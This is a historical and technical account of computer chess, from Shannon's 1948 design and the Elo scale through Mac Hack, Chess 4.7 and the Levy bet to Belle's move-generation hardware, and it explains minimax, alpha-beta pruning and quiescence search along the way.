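# Computer chess from novice to superhuman: the long climb through the human range

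## How chess strength is rated and how a program chooses a move

The earliest chess programs, in the 1950s, played about as well as a human beginner. On 11 May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a program on a phone now plays better than any person. Few other skills have such a full record of machines passing through the whole range of human ability, and researchers have gone back to chess for evidence of how fast AI might cross that range in other fields. The record is this good largely because chess players already had a numerical scale of strength, on which programmers could try to place their machines.

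### The Elo scale

The scale takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master who designed it for the United States Chess Federation. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it at the start of the 1970s. Only differences between ratings carry information. If one player stands D points above another, the score that player should expect per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, is

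E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In its current rating regulations FIDE (2023) works from a printed table instead of the formula, but the two stay close:

| Rating gap | Expected score, formula | Expected score, FIDE's table | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.92 | 10 to 1 |

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the chance of winning. A player 200 points stronger might get the same expected score from 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games as from 52 wins and 48 draws. The curve of actual results is also slightly flatter than the predicted one. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that players with a 200-point advantage score slightly under 75% in practice because ratings are uncertain.

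The last column of the table shows that the odds, meaning the stronger player's expected points divided by the weaker player's, depend only on the rating gap. Rearranging the formula gives E / (1 − E) = 10^(D/400), so every 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, whether the step runs from 1000 to 1100 or from 2700 to 2800. This property matters most for the history of chess programs, because a program that gains 40 points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Over the 2,082 points from a beginner at 800 to the best human rating on record, 2882, the formula gives odds of about 160,000 to 1. No match could check this figure, and FIDE's table gives the stronger player the full point for any gap above 735. A long chain of players in between connects the two ends of the scale.

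After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K sets how quickly ratings respond. FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players under 2400 and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. A player rated 2400 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 2600, so a win adds 10 × (1 − 0.24) = 7.6 points, a draw adds 2.6 and a loss subtracts 2.4. When K is 10, new results replace the old ones in a rating after roughly 75 games, according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, part of an older edition of its handbook.

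Chess machines seldom played many serious games against people, so much of their early history is recorded as performance ratings. A performance rating is the rating that would have predicted a player's score in one event. It is noisy because a single game can change it substantially. By FIDE's table, scoring 7½ points from ten games against opponents averaging 2400 gives a performance rating of 2593, but if one of the wins had been a loss, it would be 2510.

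FIDE's regulations describe the rating scale as arbitrary. Its zero point has no meaning, and adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating measures a player's strength only relative to a pool, the set of players who have met one another directly or through shared opponents. Regan reports that FIDE's ratings and those of national federations drift apart even though their pools overlap. Chess programs, now called engines, mostly play other engines, and linking their ratings to human ratings becomes a separate problem once people stop playing them.

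*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, puts a beginner's rating at 800, an average player's at 1500 and professional level at 2200. Players informally call anyone above 2200 a master. FIDE requires a rating of 2400 for the title of international master and 2500 for grandmaster. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2882, in May 2014.

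The lower landmarks are less certain than the upper ones. AI Impacts took 800, 1500 and 2200 from the text of a Wikipedia article, and FIDE publishes no rating under 1400, so a beginner at 800 is not on the official list. AI Impacts also suspects that the top figure, 2882, is higher than it would have been without chess programs, because the best players learn from them. People have not held that level. In December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Carlsen still led the list, but at 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010.

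### From a position to a move

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) set out the basic design of a chess program. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, wrote that both chess programs and chess machines still followed it. In this design, a move generator lists the legal moves in a position. An evaluation function gives a position a number that shows which side is better and by how much. A search looks ahead through possible moves and carries the numbers from future positions back to the current one.

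Move generation is routine, but it is slow if programmed naively, because bishops, rooks and queens slide until something blocks them. One way to speed it up is to match the board's 64 squares to the 64 bits that a modern processor handles at a time. A single number can then record where all the white rooks stand, and a couple of machine instructions can update the squares they reach.

Programmers put chess knowledge into the evaluation function, which usually counts in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In Regan's account, a knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen between 850 and 1,000. The function then adds or subtracts for features of the position, such as a far-advanced pawn that no enemy pawn can stop, two pawns stuck on the same file, how freely the pieces can move, or how well the king is sheltered. Material normally outweighs all of these features combined.

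The resulting number is an estimate. A program cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of ply (one ply is a move by one player) and treats the estimates there as if they were results. If it could follow every line to the end, it would need only three values, for win, draw and loss, and the search would solve chess.

Minimax search is the rule for carrying those estimates back. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program looks two ply ahead and evaluates the nine positions it reaches, in pawns, from White's side:

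| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| B | −2.0 | +4.0 | +0.9 | −2.0 |
| C | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth the smallest number in its row. White plays A because its value, +0.3, is the largest of the three. Move B can lead to the best of the nine positions for White, at +4.0, but only if Black blunders. A deeper search alternates the same two operations, taking the minimum where Black is to move and the maximum where White is, until it has worked back to the position on the board.

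### Alpha-beta pruning

Minimax evaluates all nine positions in this example, but six are enough to choose the move. Suppose the program works through the rows from the top. It needs all three evaluations in row A, which show that White can count on +0.3. In row B, the first reply gives −2.0. Black can hold move B to −2.0 or less whatever the other two replies are worth, so B cannot beat A and the program skips the rest of the row. In row C, the first reply gives +0.8, so C could still beat A. The second gives +0.1, which is below +0.3, so the program skips the third.

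This is alpha-beta pruning. Hsu explains it in terms of refutations, where one good reply is enough to reject a bad move. Alpha is the score that the side to move has already secured elsewhere, +0.3 in the example. Beta is the equivalent score for the opponent, and it is used in deeper trees. If Black could have held White to +6 with a different earlier move, and the program now finds a White move worth +7, it can stop searching that position because Black would never allow it.

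Alpha-beta returns the same value as minimax, so a full-width search, which covers every legal move to a set depth, can use it safely. A selective search drops moves that only look unpromising, so it may drop the best one.

How much work alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. Had it begun with B, gone on to C and finished with A, it would have found no cutoffs and evaluated all nine positions. Had it started row C with the reply worth +0.1, five evaluations would have done. Five is the minimum. Tony Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the general formula, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975: with W moves in every position and a search of D ply, even perfect ordering leaves

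W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

final positions to evaluate, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For three moves and two ply that is 3 + 3 − 1.

### The cost of looking deeper

Real chess positions have 30 to 40 legal moves, about 35 on average, so a full search to a depth of D ply reaches about 35^D final positions. That is 1,225 positions at two ply, about 1.5 million at four, about 1.8 billion at six, and more than 3 × 10^18 at twelve, which is six moves ahead for each side. With ideal move ordering, alpha-beta cuts the twelve-ply total to about 3.7 billion, roughly twice the square root of the full number. This is because the program must look at every reply to a good move but only one reply to a bad one, so along most lines the tree branches fully at every second ply and hardly at all in between. Good ordering therefore lets a program search about twice as deep for the same work.

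The effective branching factor is how many times more positions a program must search to look one ply deeper. For plain minimax it is about 35. For alpha-beta it is at best about 6, close to the square root of 35, and Regan treats that as roughly the limit of what cutoffs alone can do. The alpha-beta factor is an average over pairs of ply. The Knuth–Moore formula gives 69 positions at two ply, 1,259 at three and 2,449 at four, so the third ply multiplies the work by about eighteen and the fourth about doubles it.

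Because each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by a constant factor, search depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions examined. A computer a thousand times faster can search slightly less than four ply deeper. Measured rating gains also follow the logarithm of computing power.

Because so much depends on trying good moves first, programmers work hard at guessing which those are. The usual method is iterative deepening, in which the program searches to one ply, then starts again and searches to two, then three, and so on until its time runs out. Each round ranks the moves for the next, and at a branching factor of 6 all the earlier rounds together take only about a fifth as long as the last one. Programs also give priority to "killer" moves, replies that have just refuted a neighbouring move, because the same reply, such as a threat of mate, often works against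 other moves too.

Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, so programs use a transposition table to avoid repeating searches. The program stores each result in this table, along with the depth of the search, and checks the table before searching a position. If the stored search was deep enough, the program uses its result instead of searching that branch again. To find entries quickly, most programs assign a fixed random 64-bit number to each of the 768 combinations of piece and square, plus a few more for castling rights and similar details. They combine the numbers for the current position by exclusive-or. Applying the same number twice cancels it, so after a move the program can remove the numbers that no longer apply and add the new ones without recomputing the rest.

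A search can still misjudge a position if it stops partway through an exchange, a problem Shannon had already pointed out. If the last ply of a line is White's queen taking a pawn, the evaluation function counts an extra pawn for White, even though Black's next move would capture the queen. Quiescence search addresses this by continuing past the set depth along forcing moves only. In its simplest form, the side to move can either accept the current evaluation or make a capture. The opponent then has the same choice, and the line ends when one side runs out of captures or declines to continue.

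Hsu cites a measurement from James Gillogly's 1978 doctoral thesis, in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that searched four ply deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while four more ply of ordinary search can multiply it by a thousand. This is one result from one program, and the gain may differ elsewhere, but because quiescence search adds so many fewer positions, the gain would have to be much smaller before it stopped being worthwhile. By the late 1990s, Hsu wrote, every modern program used quiescence search in some form and usually spent at least half its computing time on it.

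## The first chess programs, 1948 to 1966

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, finished his design for a chess program in October 1948, before any computer had played a game. He first showed why perfect play was infeasible. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 1,000 possible combinations of a move by White and a reply by Black, and 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games of 40 moves a side. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. (The division gives about 10^106 years.) A dictionary listing the right move for every position was also infeasible, because he calculated that there were about 10^43 ways to place all 32 pieces on the board, not counting positions after captures.

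A practical program would have to estimate the value of a position, and Shannon offered a sample evaluation function for doing so. It counts a pawn as one point and values the other pieces much as later programs did. It subtracts half a point for each doubled, isolated or backward pawn (a backward pawn has fallen behind its neighbours) and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The king is worth 200 points, more than everything else combined, so checkmate is the greatest possible loss. Shannon described the half-point and tenth-of-a-point weights as rough guesses.

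### Type A and type B

Shannon then described two ways to search. A type A program runs a full-width search, while a type B program searches selectively, following the moves that pass a preliminary test until the position is quiet.

Shannon expected type A to play slowly and badly. Looking three moves ahead for each side requires about a billion evaluations. Even at one microsecond each, a speed he called very optimistic, that would take more than 16 minutes per move. The program would also stop at three moves even in the middle of an exchange. Strong human players consider far fewer positions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move, and in the case Shannon cited, the master considered 16 lines and 44 positions in all.

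Shannon's Type B program needed two additions to the basic design. The first was a test of whether a position was stable enough to evaluate. If it wasn't, for example because a piece was under attack by a less valuable one, the program would search further, up to a limit of perhaps ten moves. The second was a score for how much each move was worth examining, high for checks, captures and attacks and low for most quiet moves. The score required rose with depth, so the program would examine nearly all its own first moves but only the more forceful replies. Shannon warned against filtering out moves that merely look bad, because leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, for instance, is often very strong. He thought that with both additions a computer would play a fairly strong game at about human speed.

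Shannon's case against type A assumed plain minimax, because nobody had yet described alpha-beta pruning. With 30 legal moves in each position and a search six ply deep, alpha-beta with perfect move ordering reduces the final positions from 729 million to about 54,000, which his imaginary machine could evaluate in under a tenth of a second. No real program orders its moves perfectly, but much of the computation that made full-width search look hopeless was avoidable. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* attributes early programmers' preference for type B to the lack of alpha-beta and to de Groot's experiments.

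### From paper to the IBM 704

Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne wrote the rules of a chess program, later known as Turochamp, in the late summer of 1948. The program considered every move and every reply, then followed only certain captures, such as recaptures and captures of undefended pieces. It scored the resulting positions on factors including material, mobility and king safety. The UC Irvine course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) class the program as type B, though its first two ply were full-width and its search of captures worked much like later quiescence searches.

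Turing tried and failed to get Turochamp running on the Ferranti Mark 1 computer in Manchester. In 1952 he worked through its rules by hand in a game against Alick Glennie, a computer scientist, taking up to half an hour over a move, and the program lost in 29 moves. Programmers who rebuilt Turochamp for a conference in 2012 could not at first reproduce this game. They found that Turing had departed from his own rules on the first move, advancing the king's pawn two squares when the rules gave a higher score for one. He had apparently skipped the arithmetic when a move looked obviously right, so the game partly reflects his own judgment.

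The Ferranti machine did run a program by Turing's colleague Dietrich Prinz in November 1951, but it only solved puzzles with a forced mate in two moves. The first program to play whole games on a computer used a smaller version of chess, with a six-by-six board and no bishops. Paul Stein and Mark Wells wrote it in 1956 for the MANIAC I computer at Los Alamos. It was a type A program of about 600 instructions that searched four ply and added scores for material and mobility. A position on the small board has about 22 legal moves instead of 35, so four ply led to about 234,000 final positions instead of 1.5 million. Each move still took 12 minutes according to UC Irvine, or about 20 by another account. At the same speed, a four-ply search on a full board would have taken more than an hour.

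MANIAC played three games. In the first it played itself. In the second it lost to the mathematician Martin Kruskal, a strong player who started without his queen. In the third it took 23 moves to beat a laboratory assistant who had learned the rules within the previous week. This was the first time a computer had beaten a person at a chess-like game.

In about 1957, Alex Bernstein and three colleagues wrote a program for the IBM 704 that played full chess. History of Information, a website on the history of computing, calls it the first complete chess program. It too looked four ply ahead, which took about eight minutes, but as a type B program it kept only the seven most plausible moves in each position. Seven moves at each of four ply lead to 2,401 final positions, 625 times fewer than a full-width search would reach. This reduction made the full board practical on a machine of that period,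 provided that the right move was usually among the seven.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon took selection further in their 1958 program, known as NSS after their initials. It ran on the JOHNNIAC computer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. An article by L. Stephen Coles in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, describes it as the first program meant to imitate how human grandmasters play. NSS used goals such as keeping the material balance, controlling the centre and developing the pieces. Each goal had one routine for proposing moves and another for evaluating the resulting positions. The search had no fixed depth and followed a line until the position was quiet with respect to the goals. The program could then accept the first move that was good enough, without looking for the best.

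Shannon had advised against modelling chess programs on human players. He wrote that computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so they should calculate more than people do. The NSS project still contributed to the kind of search that later programs used. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, Newell and Simon invented alpha-beta pruning, and John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno each invented it independently.

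### Kotok-McCarthy and the Moscow match

McCarthy, an AI researcher then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggested alpha-beta to five students who wrote a chess program between 1959 and 1962. The program is named after McCarthy and one of the students, Alan Kotok. It combined alpha-beta with a plausible-move generator like Bernstein's and took five to twenty minutes per move on an IBM 7090.

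In 1965 McCarthy, by then at Stanford, visited the Soviet Union, where a group at the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow challenged him to a match. The Moscow program was type A. The two sides began four games in late 1966 and exchanged moves by telegraph for nine months. Moscow won three points to one. Its program searched three ply in the first two games, which it drew, and five ply in the other two, which it won.

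The match was a lopsided test of the two strategies. The American program was three years out of date when Moscow issued the challenge, and Richard Greenblatt at MIT already knew of some of its faults. The match also had only four games. The change in search depth partway through is more informative, because the Moscow program did better against the same opponent when it searched two ply deeper, though it played only two games at each depth.

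Selective programs had a weakness that deeper search could not repair. If the filter removed one of the program's own moves, the program could miss a win, and if it removed a reply by the opponent, the program could overlook a loss that a much shallower full-width search would have found. Even a filter that kept the best move in 95 positions out of 100 would discard the program's own best move about twice in a 40-move game, and it would make similar omissions throughout the thousands of positions in the search. Many of these would be harmless because another move was nearly as good. The serious ones came in tactical positions, where a single move wins or saves the game. That move is often a sacrifice, which a simple rule is likely to reject. The Chessprogramming wiki names these missed tactics as the main risk of type B, which nevertheless remained the usual choice until the 1970s.

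### The ten-year forecast

According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Simon said in 1957 that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. He made the forecast in a lecture written with Newell, on the condition that the rules did not bar the machine from competing. In the same lecture, he predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem.

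Newell and Simon's argument rested mainly on heuristics and had little to do with faster hardware. Heuristics are rules of thumb that narrow the search for an answer without guaranteeing success. They argued that computers had so far been useful mainly for problems with a known solution procedure, but that people solve most other problems with heuristics, which researchers were beginning to understand well enough to program. Newell, Shaw and Simon had already written the Logic Theorist, a program that used heuristics to prove theorems in symbolic logic. In the lecture, Newell and Simon also said that computers could learn, and they concluded that the range of problems computers could handle would widen quickly.

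This was a reason to think that a computer could eventually play like a master, but it didn't show how long that would take, because nobody had measured how much a given improvement in heuristics would raise playing strength. If programs then played at about 800 on the modern scale, reaching a champion's level of about 2700 by 1967 would have required a gain of 190 points a year. At the end of the ten years, the best program, Greenblatt's Mac Hack, played at about the level of an ordinary club member.

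### How strong the early programs were

No program of this period had a rating, and the ratings given in later histories are hard to trace. A chart in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Robot* (1999) puts a machine at about 800 in 1957, and a chart in Coles's 2002 article in *Dr. Dobb's* puts one above 1000 in around 1950. AI Impacts looked into both figures and found no source for either. Coles's figure is especially doubtful, since no computer could play a full game in 1950 and the programs it might refer to existed only on paper.

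AI Impacts adopted Moravec's figure, partly because he seemed the more reliable of the two and partly because it preferred to err towards a narrow human range. Starting in 1957 instead of 1950 shortens the time computers took to cross that range by seven years. Moravec's machine was probably Bernstein's program. AI Impacts also took that program to be the first complete one, so it concluded that computers were at beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all. They could have started lower. Shannon played a few games against a procedure that picked legal moves at random, and he usually checkmated it within four or five moves. The first complete programs started well above that level because they used search and evaluation from the beginning.

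The surviving games are weak evidence of where the programs stood in the beginner's range. MANIAC's win came on a reduced board against someone who had known the rules for a week, and weaker players sometimes win single games. Its loss to Kruskal is stronger evidence. Roger Sayle solved that game by computer in 2023 and found that MANIAC could have forced a win from its first move. Failing to win with an extra queen is typical of a beginner, even against a strong opponent.

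Descriptions of Bernstein's program vary more. UC Irvine calls it a passable amateur, and History of Information reports that it could beat an inexperienced player, but it lost the game that Bernstein and a colleague published in 1958. Kotok compared his own program to an amateur with about 100 games' experience. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, it could beat amateurs by 1962, but by then it had played only parts of four games. One of these appears in Kotok's thesis, and the forum user sje's transcription in *The game in appendix 3* marks it as unfinished.

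The ratings of later programs suggest an upper limit for the strength of earlier ones. Mac Hack had an official American rating of about 1523, and Marsland describes it as demonstrably better than every program before it. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, writing for ChessBase, puts the programs of 1970 at roughly 1400. Bernstein's 1957 program was presumably some way below both figures. A rating of 800 is a reasonable guess, though 500 or 1100 would fit the games about as well.

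An error of that size makes little difference to the pace of the climb. If programs started at 800 and reached a champion's level of about 2800 in 1997, they gained an average of 50 points a year. With a start at 500 the average would be 58, and with a start at 1100 it would be 43.

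## From the first rated program to the Levy match, 1967 to 1978

### Mac Hack VI

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT and a fair chess player, wrote the first chess program with an official rating after visiting John McCarthy's office at Stanford in 1965 and seeing printouts of the Kotok-McCarthy program's analysis. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), he recalled being horrified by the analysis. As he remembered the settings, the program examined four moves at each of the first two ply, then three, then two, and only one at the deepest levels. When a search examines only one move, it has no alternatives to compare it with, so it can't correct a mistake in how the moves were ranked. Greenblatt thought the program would have played much better if it had examined seven moves at each of two ply and searched no deeper.

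Greenblatt started his own program in mid-November 1966, according to *The Greenblatt Chess Program* (Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker, 1967). It became known as Mac Hack VI, after MIT's Project MAC and the PDP-6 computer. In tournaments it examined 15 moves at each of the first two ply, 9 at each of the next two and 7 at the fifth. These widths lead to 127,575 final positions, about 400 times fewer than a full-width search to five ply. *MacHack Attack* (billwall) gives the program's speed as about 10 positions a second, so evaluating all 127,575 would have taken three and a half hours. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering would cut the number to 1,079, which the program could evaluate in under two minutes. Tournament rules allowed nearly three minutes a move.

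Mac Hack was slow partly because it did so much computation on each position. The PDP-6 ran 100,000 to 225,000 instructions a second, depending on the account, so the program used at least 10,000 per position. It kept running counts of the pieces attacking and defending every square, noted pins, and estimated who would come out ahead if both sides kept capturing on the same square. A plausible-move generator used this information to rank the legal moves. Past the set search depth, the program followed captures, and it looked further if two pieces were under attack at once, because one move might not save both.

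Mac Hack was also the first chess program with a transposition table, or hash table. Larry Kaufman, an MIT student and national master, compiled its opening book of 8,000 to 10,000 moves. He favoured openings that led to open positions, where short tactical calculations matter more than long manoeuvres.

The plausible-move generator could still rank the winning move last. In *Mac Hack VI competes*, Krakauer, a colleague at the laboratory, described a game in which Mac Hack could force mate by sacrificing its queen. The generator put the sacrifice at the bottom of its list, and the program normally searched only the top six or so moves. It found the mate because Greenblatt had programmed it to search every check as well, and the sacrifice gave check. It would have missed a quiet winning move ranked that low.

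Mac Hack entered its first tournament, the Massachusetts Amateur Championship, in January 1967. It lost four games and drew one, which gave it a provisional rating of 1239. Krakauer recalled that the programmers offered the draw because they knew how badly the program played endgames. That spring Mac Hack beat a player rated 1510, the first time a program had won a tournament game against a person. Its United States Chess Federation (USCF) rating reached 1493 at the end of 1967 and 1529 at the end of 1968, roughly the average for the federation's players.

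By the end of 1967, Mac Hack had won three tournament games, drawn three and lost twelve. This 25% score would fit its rating of 1493 if its opponents averaged about 1680. The rating covers several versions of the program, since Greenblatt kept changing it, sometimes between rounds. In one early game, Mac Hack won two pieces and a pawn, left its king in the middle of the board and was checkmated. Greenblatt then began adding rules for king safety.

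Its best-known game was played outside tournaments, against Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT. Dreyfus had criticised AI research in a 1965 paper for RAND and, by billwall's account, had asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old. The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert and others arranged the game in 1967. Dreyfus threatened to win the program's queen, but Mac Hack kept giving check until it could force an exchange of queens, and it later checkmated him. Herbert Simon enjoyed the game and called the players "two woodpushers". Greenblatt told the Computer History Museum that Dreyfus was a weaker player than he believed, so the win embarrassed a critic but added little to the tournament evidence of the program's strength.

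### Northwestern's move to full-width search

In 1968 Larry Atkin, David Slate and Keith Gorlen, graduate students at Northwestern University in Illinois, began a selective program called Chess. It won the first annual tournament for chess programs, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held in New York in 1970, and the next two. The chess master David Levy, who helped run the tournaments from 1971, gave them much of the credit for the steady improvement in programs. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalled programmers trading ideas while their games were still going on. Greenblatt stayed away from the tournaments because he thought programs still had so many bugs that a contest between two of them was close to random. He preferred to test his program against people.

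For the 1973 tournament, Slate and Atkin replaced their program with Chess 4.0, which searched every legal move. *Chess 4.5* (Slate and Atkin, 1988), a chapter first published in the 1970s, gives largely practical reasons for the change. A full-width program was easier to debug in the few months available. It was also less nerve-racking to watch in competition, because they had found it hard to predict what their old, selective program would play, or why. And it was about as fast, because the time the old program spent choosing which moves to search was enough to search them all.

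This seems less surprising given how alpha-beta works. If the program first tries a reply that refutes a move, alpha-beta skips the other replies, so a filter that reduces 35 replies to 10 saves no searching but still takes time to run. Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, gives the growing speed of computers as another motive. Shannon had worried that a program might discard a winning sacrifice because it looked bad, and full-width search removed that risk within its set depth.

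Chess 4.0 won the 1973 tournament with three wins and a draw. Over the next few years, Slate and Atkin made full-width search practical by combining iterative deepening, a transposition table, quiescence search and a board stored as 64-bit patterns.

Another saving is now called lazy evaluation, which Hsu believed Slate and Atkin were the first to describe. Before working out the finer features of a position, the program compared the material on the board with the expected score. If one side had lost a queen for nothing, no adjustment for pawns or mobility could close the gap, so the program skipped the rest of the calculation. This especially helps a full-width program, because it spends much of its time on positions that follow terrible moves. Hsu estimated that in a 12-ply full-width search, 60 to 90 per cent of final positions are off balance by more than a pawn.

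Later programmers kept this combination and refined it, which is why Hsu wrote in 1999 that all modern chess programs and machines were clones of Chess 4.5 in one way or another. Few of the parts were new. Mac Hack had already used a transposition table, and Turing's paper program had followed captures. Northwestern's programmers made the parts work together in a full-width search that beat the selective programs of the day and got stronger whenever it ran on a faster computer.

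By 1978 the program, now Chess 4.7, examined about 3,600 positions a second, or some 430,000 in two minutes, on a Control Data Cyber 176, one of the fastest computers available. With 35 legal moves per position and perfect move ordering, a six-ply search needs about 86,000 final positions and a seven-ply search about 1.5 million, so the program could search six ply in an ordinary middlegame but not seven. In a recorded game from December 1978, it searched six ply, and quiescence search extended its predicted line to eight.

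### Results against people

Chess won tournaments against other programs, but only games against people could place it on the human scale. It played people more often as it improved.

| Date | Program | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1968 | Mac Hack VI | Tournament play since January 1967 | 1529 |
| January 1974 | Chess 4.0 | 4½ out of 6 at Northwestern | 1736 (performance) |
| July 1976 | Chess 4.5 | 5–0 in a Class B section, California | 1722 |
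| February 1977 | Chess 4.5 | 5–1 in the Minnesota Open | none given |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | Tournament play to date | 2030 |

The 1976 result surprised Slate and Atkin. According to Frey, in *CHESS 4.5*, they had always put their program in Class C, one step below Class B, which covers ratings from 1600 to 1799. One of its opponents called it the strongest 1572 player he had ever seen. The program was the same version that had played in the 1975 ACM tournament, but it ran on a more powerful computer. Its rating of 1722 was probably too low, because official ratings take time to catch up with a player who has suddenly improved. Another estimate puts its performance in the event at 1950, although a perfect score sets only a lower limit on a player's strength.

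The Minnesota Open was a harder test, with opponents in the upper part of Class A and in the expert class, which starts at 2000. A score of 5–1 corresponds to playing about 280 points above the average opponent. If the opponents averaged 2000, the program's performance rating was near 2280, above the usual mark for a master. Six games are too few for a reliable estimate, and the 1978 rating of 2030, based on 31 tournament games, is more reliable. The climb from 1529 to 2030 took a little under ten years, an average of just over 50 points a year. Progress was uneven, and Frey described the early 1970s as a time of high hopes and relatively little progress, followed by the rapid gains of 1976 and 1977.

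Chess also beat two grandmasters, under conditions that favoured it. In September 1977 it defeated Michael Stean, rated 2485, in a game where Stean had five minutes for all his moves and the program averaged seven seconds per move. Fast games suit a full-width program because it still checks every short tactical line, while people short of time start to overlook them. Hsu notes that another 11 years passed before a computer beat a grandmaster in a game at normal speed. Walter Browne, the United States champion, lost to the program in May 1978 while playing 43 other opponents at the same time.

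### The Levy bet

The best test of the program against a strong player came from a bet made ten years earlier. In August 1968 Levy, then the Scottish champion, beat McCarthy at chess at a party in Edinburgh, during a workshop run by the AI researcher Donald Michie. McCarthy said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who had easily beaten the Kotok program a few weeks before, thought this was nonsense and offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary of £895. McCarthy called across to Michie, who asked for half of the bet. They shook hands on it but never wrote down the terms, which were that Levy would win if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978.

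Papert soon joined the bet with £250, accepting a term of ten years although he had first wanted five. Ed Kozdrowicki, co-author of a chess program called COKO, added another £250 a few years later. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. He also made a side bet that if a program beat Levy, he would have helped to develop it.

Levy, who became an international master in 1969, saw no point in a formal challenge match until 1977, because no program was good enough. On 1 April 1977 he played Chess 4.5. He exchanged queens on move 20 and then used a rook's pawn to win the game. He began advancing the pawn on move 26, and it reached the far end of the board on move 41. The program lost a rook as a result. The advance took 30 ply, five times the depth the program could search in full. Frey attributed the defeat to the program's inability to make long-range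 plans.

The deciding match took place in Toronto in late August and early September 1978. It was limited to six games, and each player had two hours for the first 40 moves. Chess 4.7 ran on a Cyber 176 in Minnesota, and operators relayed the moves by telephone. Levy mostly avoided tactics. He aimed for quiet, closed positions in which nothing decisive could happen within the program's search depth, and waited for the program to weaken its position with aimless moves.

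The plan did not always work. In one of the early games the program reached a winning position, and Levy drew only by outplaying it in the endgame. He lost the fourth game after trying the Latvian Gambit, a sharp and doubtful opening that led to the kind of position he had been avoiding. This was the first time a computer had beaten an international master at normal tournament speed. Levy won the other three games and the match by 3½ to 1½, the score given in Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*.

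By the Elo formula, Levy's 70% score means he played about 147 points better than the program. If he is placed at 2400, the level associated with his title, Chess 4.7's performance rating was roughly 2250. If he had won the gambit game too, the same calculation would give 2018, so the match is consistent with the program's official rating of 2030 but also with a considerably higher one. Levy had also spent years watching programs play and knew where they went wrong. Most of the program's tournament opponents had no such experience, so its official rating may have overstated its strength.

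Levy concluded that he had been right in 1968, but he admitted that the program was far stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet, and wrote that very little would surprise him now. The international master Edward Lasker, who had himself lost games to Chess 4.7, withdrew his claim that computers could not play like a master. Michie, McCarthy and Papert all paid promptly, according to a letter from Levy reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki. Greenblatt thought in hindsight that Levy had been only a few years ahead of the machines. They took somewhat longer than that to catch up. Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984, and McCarthy's forecast came true only in 1989, when Levy lost a match to Deep Thought.

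## Special-purpose machines from Belle to Deep Thought, 1978 to 1989

Chess 4.7 needed one of the fastest computers in the world to search six ply, and it still lost its match with David Levy in 1978. A team that wanted to search deeper could write for a faster supercomputer or build circuits that only played chess. Both approaches produced world computer champions in the 1980s. The circuits were much cheaper, and by the end of 1988 a group of graduate students had built the strongest chess machine with them.

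### Belle's circuits

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, and Joe Condon built Belle at Bell Laboratories. Their first move generator, from 1976, went through the board one step at a time, much as a program does. One register stepped through the squares until it found a piece belonging to the side to move. A counter supplied the steps the piece could make, a second register held the destination, and a test circuit compared the move with the board. In 1978 they added circuits for evaluation and for the transposition table, and Belle examined 5,000 positions a second. It beat Chess 4.7 that year and won the ACM tournament.

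The 1980 version examined about 160,000 positions a second. Its move generator had a transmitter and a receiver for each of the 64 squares, so all the squares could work at once. Hsu, who used the same basic method in his own chips, describes how it finds a move. Suppose White is to move, a white pawn and a white rook both attack the black queen, and a white bishop attacks a black knight. Every white piece sends signals along the lines on which it can move. The signals pass through empty squares and stop at occupied ones. Some reach the queen and the knight, and an arbitration circuit picks the more valuable piece, the queen. The queen's square then sends signals back along every line from which a piece could attack it. These reach the pawn and the rook, and the circuit picks the less valuable one, so the first move generated is pawn takes queen.

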